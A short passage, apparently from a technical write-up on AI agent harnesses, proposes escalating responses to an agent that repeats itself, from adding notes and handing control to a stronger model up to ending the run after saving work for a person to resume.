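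A harness could therefore respond in stages. A first alarm might only restore a missing record or add a factual note about the repeated results, and the agent could continue in either case. If the pattern persists, a stronger model could take over for a couple of steps, as in LoopRoute. Refusing a call requires stronger evidence, ideally that the call only reads information and that nothing it reads has changed. Ending the run requires the strongest evidence, and the harness should save the work first so that a person can resume it after a false alarm.
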